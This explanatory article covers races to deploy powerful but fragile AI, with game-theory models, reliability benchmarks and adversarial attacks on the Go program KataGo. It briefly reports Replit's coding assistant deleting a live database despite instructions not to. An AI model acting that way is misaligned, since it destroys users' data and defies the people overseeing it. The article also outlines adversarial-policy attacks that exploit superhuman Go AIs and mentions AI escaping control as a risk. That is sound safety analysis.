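# Competitive pressure to deploy powerful but fragile AI, and whether rivals must build it too

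## Powerful but fragile AI systems and the pressure to deploy them

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems almost always do better than the alternatives but, on rare occasions, fail so badly that the harm outweighs the earlier gains. Competing companies and states have reasons to deploy such systems early, and each must consider that a rival may do so first. Research on this subject draws on engineering, to understand how machines fail, and on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

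The pressure to deploy powerful but fragile AI drew wide attention in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing", which means holding the speed of AI development to what safety work can keep up with. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and others who run American AI companies backed the idea soon afterwards, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in favour of developing the tools that pacing would need. Critics answered that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established firms. Each firm may also reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead, a problem that no firm can solve alone.

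### Average and worst-case performance

Most benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) report average-case performance, which is how well a system does over typical uses. Worst-case performance is how badly it can do on the inputs or in the conditions that suit it least. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measures the gap between the two for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, by subtracting an agent's lowest score at the hardest difficulty level from its average score under static conditions. It also reports the mean of the worst fifth of runs, which depends less on one unlucky run.

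A system is catastrophically fragile if it performs well on average but has rare failures that cause very large harm. Poor worst-case performance does not by itself make a system dangerous. A translation program that garbles one sentence in a thousand, for example, does little harm.

The usual way of building a learning system does little to prevent this. A training procedure runs the system on many examples, scores the results, and adjusts the system's internal values to raise the average score. Unless the developer penalises it more heavily, a failure that occurs in one example out of 10,000 has a weight of one ten-thousandth in that average, so a slight improvement on common cases can raise the score more than fixing the rare one. If the failure never occurs in the examples, training exerts no pressure against it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021)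 uses the stop sign to show how many rare cases there can be. A sign may be tilted, half hidden, or printed on a shirt, and a driver should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down.

Ordinary testing can also miss rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a tester needs at least 1/ε trials to be confident that a failure rate is below some small number ε. If a car maker decides that one accident in which its self-driving car is at fault would outweigh the benefits of 100 million faultless miles, it must test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles before it can tell whether the car is worth releasing. In one of their experiments, a simulated humanoid trained for 300,000 episodes to stay on its feet fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Someone who watched 10,000 episodes would have had a more than 90% chance of seeing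 no fall.

A directed search finds failures far faster. Uesato and colleagues used records of earlier, clumsier versions of the humanoid to predict where the finished one would fall, and found a failure after a median of 33 episodes. The method relies on the finished system failing in ways related to how its predecessors failed, so it would miss a new kind of failure.

For language models, the trouble is mostly scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. A behaviour that never appears in testing can therefore appear soon after release, even if the public asks the same kind of question as the testers.

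### Why an adopter switches

An organisation may adopt a fragile system even when it knows the odds of failure. Suppose an old system yields a value of 1 per use. A new one yields 1.2, but once in 10,000 uses it fails and causes a loss of 5,000, of which the organisation bears only a tenth. Its expected loss per use is 500 divided by 10,000, or 0.05, so the new system is worth 1.2 − 0.05 = 1.15 to the organisation, which therefore switches. Society's expected loss per use is 5,000 divided by 10,000, or 0.5, so the new system is worth only 0.7 to society, which would do better to keep the old one.

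The adopter would choose differently only if it had to bear more than 40 per cent of the damage, since 40 per cent of 0.5 equals the 0.2 it gains on ordinary uses. An adopter that doesn't know the failure rate can make the same choice. A trial of 1,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of passing without a failure, and an adopter that relied on it would put the value at 1.2. Better testing would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't change the decision of an adopter that knows the failure rate and leaves others to bear the damage.

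Now suppose a competitor has already switched, and another tenth of the cost of its failures falls on the firm that has not. At equal volumes of use, that firm loses 0.05 per use whether or not it switches. It gets 0.95 if it keeps the old system and 1.10 if it switches, so the gain from switching is still 0.15. The gain is larger if customers are also leaving for the competitor's better service. Once both have switched, each firm gets 1.10 instead of the original 1, but everyone else is worse off, and the total value of one use at each firm has dropped from 2 to 1.4.

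The example leaves three questions open. Why do companies and states adopt fragile systems, knowingly or not? Must a rival match them by deploying a comparable system of its own? Should that rival hope the other side's system works or breaks?

When he was US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work asked how the United States would respond if competitors had autonomous weapons that decide faster than people do, "even if they're bad" (quoted in Arnold and Toner, 2021, *AI Accidents*). Whether to match such weapons is a hard question because speed may win an engagement even where judgement is poor.

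If a system's failure hurts only the side that deployed it, a rival may gain, but in a shared catastrophe the failure harms every competitor. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported several American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a false alarm and did not pass it on. If he had, the Soviet Union would probably have launched a nuclear counterstrike, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). The United States therefore had a strong reason to want the Soviet system to work.

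Pre-emptive development means building a dangerous system that no rival has yet, because a rival might otherwise have it first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as skilled people across all kinds of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite the recommendation as an example of a wider view that they reject. Pre-emptive developers have to forecast what a rival will build, whereas those matching an existing system can look at what the rival has built. Acting on the forecast can help make it true, because the rival may see the programme and start one too.

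### The idea of an AI race

Racing means developing or deploying AI as fast as possible, giving up some safety to stay ahead of a rival or catch up with one. In the 2023 *Overview*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, then at the Center for AI Safety, treated races as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, along with malicious use, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. They argue that choices that make sense for each competitor can be ruinous for all of them. Firms that follow rigorous safety procedures release their products later and lose ground to firms that don't, so even developers who want to be careful end up hurrying.

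Their industrial examples predate AI. Ford, under pressure from imported cars in the 1960s, planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, hurrying to answer Airbus, released an airliner after inadequate testing and pilot training, and 346 people died in two crashes. These cases make it credible that competition leads firms to cut corners, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does, since the projects are remembered only because of the disasters. In both cases, the harm fell mostly on customers and the firm itself, not on competitors.

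Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical choice in the military AI race. Leaders believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, which could cause extinction, and that refraining carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Hendrycks and colleagues write that rational leaders may accept the 10 per cent risk. If autonomy removes the risk of defeat entirely, and losing control does mean extinction, accepting it is rational only if the leaders regard extinction as less than about ten times as bad as losing the war. The two probabilities are invented, and the case leaves out the enemy's decision, which may depend on what the leaders do.

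### Two games

Game theory can model that decision. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is dominant if it gives a player the best result whatever the others do. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, though the outcome may still be bad for all of them.

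The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same bargain. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if neither does, both receive token sentences. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess, and both fare worse than if they had kept silent.

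Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing with the following payoffs. Two competitors, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. A's payoff comes first, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back if B holds back, and 2 by racing and 0 by holding back if B races. Racing is dominant for both, so they end at 2 each when they could have had 3. The two firms in the earlier example would face the same problem if four tenths of the cost of each failure fell on the competitor. Each would still gain 0.15 by switching, but if both switched they would finish at 0.95, below the 1 they started with.

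A coordination game has more than one equilibrium, and the players' difficulty is to arrive at the better one. The kind that matters here is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a deer only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, gives a share in the deer a value of 4, a hare 3, and a lone attempt at the deer 0. With holding back in the place of the deer and racing in the place of the hare, the table becomes:

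| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither strategy is dominant now. A does best to hold back if B holds back and to race if B races, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. A's choice depends on how much it trusts B to hold back. The expected value of holding back is 4 times the probability that B also holds back, which exceeds the 3 from racing only when A puts that probability above 75 per cent. A player who thinks the odds are even will therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

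Whether competitors are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, which is a coordination game, depends largely on how much they both stand to lose from a shared catastrophe. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that are both harmed if either one rushes. If the expected gain from rushing alone is larger than that harm, they are in a prisoner's dilemma; if it is smaller, they are in a coordination game. In a stag hunt, reassurance that the other player will hold back can be enough to prevent a race, but in a prisoner's dilemma a player who is confident of this still has a reason to race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt.

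Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In Skyrms's example, each player gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. After each round there is a 60 per cent chance of another. Two players who cooperate until the other defects can expect 5 each in total. A player who always defects against such a partner gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4.5. Cooperating is therefore better against such a partner, but defecting is still better against someone who always defects, as in a stag hunt. Players can only retaliate if there are later rounds, however, and Abraham and colleagues note that AGI would arrive only once.

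### Kinds of evidence

Formal models show which assumptions lead to a race, but they cannot establish that those assumptions hold. Small changes in the assumptions matter. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms deploy too early, but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experience. Tests of AI systems provide evidence on whether powerful systems are fragile. They can measure reliability, meaning whether a system behaves consistently, withstands disturbances, fails predictably and keeps the harm of its failures bounded, but they count only the failures that occur under test conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that recent gains in capability have improved reliability only a little.

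Experiments with people show how players choose when a researcher has fixed the payoffs, but the stakes are usually far lower than those a company or defence ministry faces. Companies and armed forces face real stakes, but their motives are mixed, and a firm that releases a product a month after its rival may have planned to do so all along. Cold War cases are complete episodes in which two sides built dangerous systems partly because they feared each other. But there are few such cases, everyone who studies them lives in a world where nuclear war did not happen, and the machines involved did not learn from data.

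## Tests of how reliability compares with performance

The clearest early case of a system that far outperformed people but could still lose in absurd ways came from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to enclose territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a free Go program released in 2019, plays far better than any professional. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure examines the positions those moves could lead to.

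*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that researchers trained in 2022 solely to beat KataGo. This adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves in repeated games against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and ending with the latest. To plan ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could give that network any position but couldn't examine its internal workings.

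The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a rematch. But when they repeated the training against this protected version, the new adversary used a different method. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unprotected KataGo, which was searching deeply enough to outplay the best humans. With more than 2,000 times as much search, which takes over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

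In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon lost almost every game, but after further training it won 47 per cent of 400 games against a version from May 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

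| Defence | New adversary's result |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on ring positions, continued to May 2024 | Won 56 per cent of games |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Won 42 per cent |
| A different type of neural network (a vision transformer) | Won 78 per cent |

In all three cases the defended program searched 16 times as deeply as KataGo did in the original 97 per cent result. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at a shallower search, using an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The defences still made attacks harder. One adversary trained against the nine-round program won 81 per cent of games when the program's search was shallow, but only 4 per cent when it searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, and they think that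 training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

Attacks in a game may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years without, as far as Wang and colleagues know, anyone exploiting either weakness, so a normal user would hardly ever have run into one. Wang and colleagues also allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. We therefore can't use their win rates to estimate how often a deployed system will fail. But their attacks show that a system can get excellent results against normal opponents for years and still have a weakness that a bad player can exploit. Tseng's results show that the weakness can be hard to remove even when developers know exactly what it looks like. This matters most where someone has a reason to search for weaknesses, as a military opponent does. For systems that face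 no such opponent, tests of everyday tasks are better evidence.

### Everyday tasks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and divided them into twelve metrics, leaving out deliberate attacks.

| Dimension | What its metrics measure | Newer models against older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four metrics) | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same | Little improvement |
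| Robustness (three) | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, when data formats change and when the user rewords the request | Most models near the maximum on tools and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability (three) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matches success better; it separates successes from failures better on only one benchmark |
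| Safety (two) | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are | Markedly fewer breaches |

The metrics are meant to separate reliability from accuracy. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures, because a user can plan around a task that the agent never completes. Three successes in five score 0.04. The robustness metrics divide accuracy under a disturbance by accuracy without it, and cap the result at 1.

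Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to apply these metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, with its randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it. The team also gave each agent five rewordings of each request and, in a separate test, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent.

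Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved substantially, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did worse when a user rephrased a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a problem.

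The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious breaches are rare and an average would hide them. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly in 99 per cent of tasks and does the worst possible thing in the other 1 per cent. Its safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a breach and the average severity, or 0.99. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, this agent would score only 0.0025 less than an otherwise identical one that never broke a rule. The team therefore reports safety separately and treats any decline in it as a hard constraint. Even the separate score greatly understates a catastrophe, because it gives a minor breach a severity of 0.25 and a grave one 1, so no failure can count as more than four times as bad as a minor one.

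On τ-bench, the most common breach was a wrong charge or refund, and serious breaches were rare. Rabanser and colleagues cite a serious one from outside the laboratory, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

The safety results from Rabanser and colleagues depend on a language model that reads the record of each run and looks for breaches, and such judges miss many breaches. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge of this kind with a stricter system that also checked server logs and applied fixed rules to every action. Even with a full transcript and the grading code, the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44 per cent) that the stricter system found. The true breach rates are therefore probably higher than those Rabanser and colleagues measured, but the decline they report could still be real if their judge misses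 about the same share of breaches for old and new models.

*Claw-Eval* mainly tested whether agents succeed repeatedly. Ye and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each task and counted the tasks each model passed at least once and those it passed every time. Across 199 office-type tasks and simulated consultations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 82.9 per cent at least once and 57.8 per cent all three times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 82.4 per cent at least once and 70.4 per cent all three times. Gemini's result varied between runs on about a quarter of the tasks and Claude's on about an eighth, a difference that a buyer who looked only at the first figure would miss.

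Ye and colleagues made calls to outside services fail at random, raising the probability of failure in steps from zero to 60 per cent. The share of tasks that models passed at least once hardly changed, but the share they passed every time fell by as much as 24 percentage points. Tasks with images and video were harder still, and the best model passed only 25.7 per cent of them in all three attempts.

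*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these tests, consists of 544 very easy prompts in groups of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

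A few percentage points of accuracy matter more than they seem to when a system has to be right many times in a row. If a process needs 20 correct answers and each has an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, the process succeeds only 54 per cent of the time.

Kelly and colleagues built each group of questions around a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the scores probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids that bias by choosing 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, whether or not models fail on them, and it still found consistent weaknesses.

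Reliability is improving. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 75.2 per cent of *Claw-Eval*'s office-type tasks on all three attempts, compared with 70.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. In Rabanser's tests, recent models broke fewer rules and stated their confidence more accurately. Some people expect the remaining unreliability to disappear as models become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that developers keep giving them harder ones.

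Improving reliability may not reduce total harm. If the failure rate halves while use triples, failures rise by half. People also supervise systems less as they get better. An erratic coding assistant is only a nuisance when a programmer reviews each suggestion, but its errors take effect at once if it acts alone. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

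### Why tests miss rare failures

All these tests find high scores alongside erratic behaviour, but most of the failures they record are minor. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of catastrophic failure is below ε, a tester needs about 3/ε trials without such a failure, three times the minimum that Uesato and colleagues give.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p for which that chance is less than 5 per cent. The largest value not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

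Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 474,000. If the developers change the system to fix that failure, they should strictly start again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

By this rule, a model that answered all 544 prompts of *Humanity's First Exam* correctly might still fail on one such prompt in 180. A model that committed no serious breach in the 26 airline tasks might still commit one in every ten such tasks. Repeating the same 26 tasks five times adds less evidence than it appears to, because the repeats aren't independent samples of what customers might ask.

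Safety-critical industries set far stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard whose highest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, and the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Proving the aviation target through flight testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers therefore also analyse how a design can fail, and the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor might fail. Nobody can yet produce a comparable list of failures for a large neural network.

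If the task is done on a computer, 1,000 copies of the AI working at once could finish 300,000 trials in 50 hours, at ten minutes per trial. Checking the results by hand would take much longer, because at five minutes each it would require 25,000 hours, or about twelve years for one full-time employee. A language model could check them faster, but if it missed 44 per cent of failures, as the judge in *Claw-Eval* did, it would have to find no failures in about 536,000 trials to support the same conclusion.

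Developers racing to release a product cut reliability testing short. After 3,000 trials, a developer can measure a 95 per cent success rate to within one percentage point, which is precise enough to compare with a rival's product. But even if none of those trials ends in catastrophe, the developer can conclude only that catastrophes happen less than once in 1,000 uses. Showing that they happen less than once in 100,000 uses would take another 297,000 trials, which would delay the release and barely change the published score.

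The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. No number of games against ordinary opponents would have revealed how KataGo performs against the ring attack, because the attacker steers the game towards the weak spot. A directed search may find one, but if it finds nothing, the tester can't use the rule to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

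If two companies' systems each fail on one case in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same case about once in a million cases. If they share every weakness, that rises to once in 1,000. A company that builds a system similar to its rival's may copy the rival's weaknesses too, so matching the rival may not protect it.

The firmest evidence again comes from Go. The adversary trained only on KataGo won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that normally beat the best humans. These shares are small, but the adversary won with a strategy that loses to amateurs. People playing the ring method themselves have beaten both programs, as well as FineArt, made by the Chinese company Tencent. Tseng and colleagues first suspected that the cause was the type of neural network these programs share. But a program they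 built with a different type had the same weakness, so they now think the likelier cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing only opponents that choose moves the way it does.

The evidence for language models is thinner and conflicting. Kelly and colleagues give examples of easy questions that models from several companies miss. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate how closely ten AI products' answers to 62 questions matched a reference answer. Eight products, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, differed from the reference on much the same questions. The average correlation between pairs of them was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical pattern, and it was still 0.84 after the team adjusted for some questions being harder for every product. Claude and Gemini matched neither the group's pattern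 nor each other's, and the correlation between the two was only 0.12.

The measure is weak because an answer can differ from the reference and still be right. The eight products scored worse than they would have with random ratings, which is hard to reconcile with their results on other tests. Also, not all ten are independent, since Microsoft's Copilot runs largely on OpenAI's models.

*CogGym* (2026) compares the judgements of models with those of people in published psychology experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match human judgements on the same experiments and miss them on the same ones. When they missed, they were typically more confident than people were. On some experiments, though, one of the two came close to human judgements while the other did little better than chance. *CogGym* concludes that switching to another company's model is unlikely, on its own,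 to close the gap with human judgement.

In *Claw-Eval*, different companies had the best model for different kinds of visual task, but every model was poor at video. Averaged across models, the share of video tasks passed in all three attempts was only 37 per cent of the share passed at least once, compared with 53 per cent for documents and images. A customer that switched suppliers might therefore get a better model for its purpose but still find it erratic on the same kind of work.

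## Models of competitors who trade safety for speed

A developer that cuts testing short to release a system sooner may fully understand the risk. Four formal models show why it might take that risk even if a disaster would hurt it as much as anyone else. In all four, caution makes a competitor slower or weaker, and each competitor decides how much caution to give up, taking its rivals into account.

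### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the simplest of the four models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, determined by luck, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Choosing a lower s therefore makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

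A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much worse the team rates a rival's victory than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a model with two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The leader wants its safety level s to be as high as possible, but a higher s makes it easier to overtake. The second team can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore does better by overtaking when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is larger than e.

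With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. If the leader instead chose a safety of 0.5 at this lower enmity, the second team could win by setting its own safety just under 0.3. Its payoff would then be just under 0.3, compared with 0.25 if the leader won. The leader always wins in this model, so the danger comes entirely from the safety it gives up to keep the second team from overtaking it.

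Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
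| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Each team must then choose its level of safety for the average case, in which cutting safety makes it slightly more likely to win but adds risk to every race it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can't be very cautious without risking its lead.

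In every row of the table, disaster is more likely with more teams. The opposite can happen when capabilities range from 0 to 5, so that skimping on safety gains a team relatively little. At an enmity of 0.5, if teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

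Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, merging them, and steering research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to firms. If n firms have equal chances of winning, each firm's expected payoff is the average level of safety multiplied by 1 − e(n − 1)/n. Every firm therefore expects to lose if they all cut safety and to gain if they all raise it, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

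The percentages themselves mean little, because Armstrong and colleagues simply assume that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. They also leave out enmity above 1, which would describe a team that prefers disaster to a rival's victory.

### When a laggard gambles

Armstrong's teams race once and cannot wait, but *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets two states delay deployment until they understand a technology better. Knowledge has three levels, and in each period a state has some chance of moving up one. It can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. The strongest version is the most likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can deploy without risk. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, while losing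 the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which lies between 0 and 1.

As a simplified example, suppose the leader will certainly win unless the laggard deploys now. The laggard's technology has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing, in which case the leader wins. The laggard loses 0 if it wins, 1 if there is a disaster, and e, its enmity towards the leader, if the leader wins. Its expected loss is therefore e if it waits and 0.2 plus half of e if it deploys. At an enmity of 0.3, the laggard waits, because its expected loss is 0.3 from waiting and 0.35 from deploying. At an enmity of 0.6, it deploys, because the expected losses are 0.6 and 0.5.

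A laggard that catches up has a better option, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a foot race. Runners who are level can hope to win honestly, and those far behind give up, but a runner who is slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner. The leader may then deploy something riskier itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

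Whether a close race between two states is safer depends on their enmity multiplied by the chance that one use of the laggard's technology ends the race. Stafford and colleagues prove that, for a certain range of risks and rates of progress, neither state takes any risk when this product is very low. When it is somewhat higher, the laggard waits while it is behind, but both states deploy if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. Above a higher threshold, the laggard gambles while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up.

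An outside country that wanted to reduce the danger might therefore help a hostile laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of both ideas. They think reducing the enmity may be more effective, since in their model more enmity never makes a disaster less likely.

### Safer technology, bolder deployment

When a technology becomes safer, competition can lead rivals to use it more boldly, which cancels some of the benefit. This is called risk compensation.

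In one of the examples that Stafford and colleagues give, the leader is one level of knowledge ahead, enmity is 0.3, and each state has a 25 per cent chance per period of moving up a level. A version one level below what a state could build has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time the state tries to use it. The overall danger then depends on the risk of the strongest version as follows:

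| Chance of disaster each time a state tries to use its strongest version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if they draw level at the second level, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both deploy the strongest | 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the strongest version they have | 17% |

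Safety research that lowers the risk of the strongest version from 25 to 16 per cent makes a disaster more than four times as likely overall. If the research lowered that version's risk to 6 per cent, the overall risk would be about 6 per cent, still higher than at the start.

Safety research is most likely to backfire between rivals whose hostility is mild enough for them to hold back their strongest technology when the danger is great. Bitter enemies are more likely to be deploying theirs already, and in that case making it safer can only help.

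Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety findings until the findings would substantially reduce the risk. Researchers could also make the weaker version safer, so that states prefer it. Their example is fully autonomous weapons. Major powers have refrained from fielding these for fear of horrific mistakes, but a modest improvement might persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough when they are not.

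This is a reason to be careful about publishing partial fixes, but a weak reason to withhold safety research in general. The sudden jumps in the table arise partly because each state has only two versions to choose from, and a smoother range of options would probably produce a more gradual response. Stafford and colleagues also assume that the states settle on the least dangerous outcome when several are possible. States that were already failing to coordinate on restraint would have less of it to abandon.

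### More firms and a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

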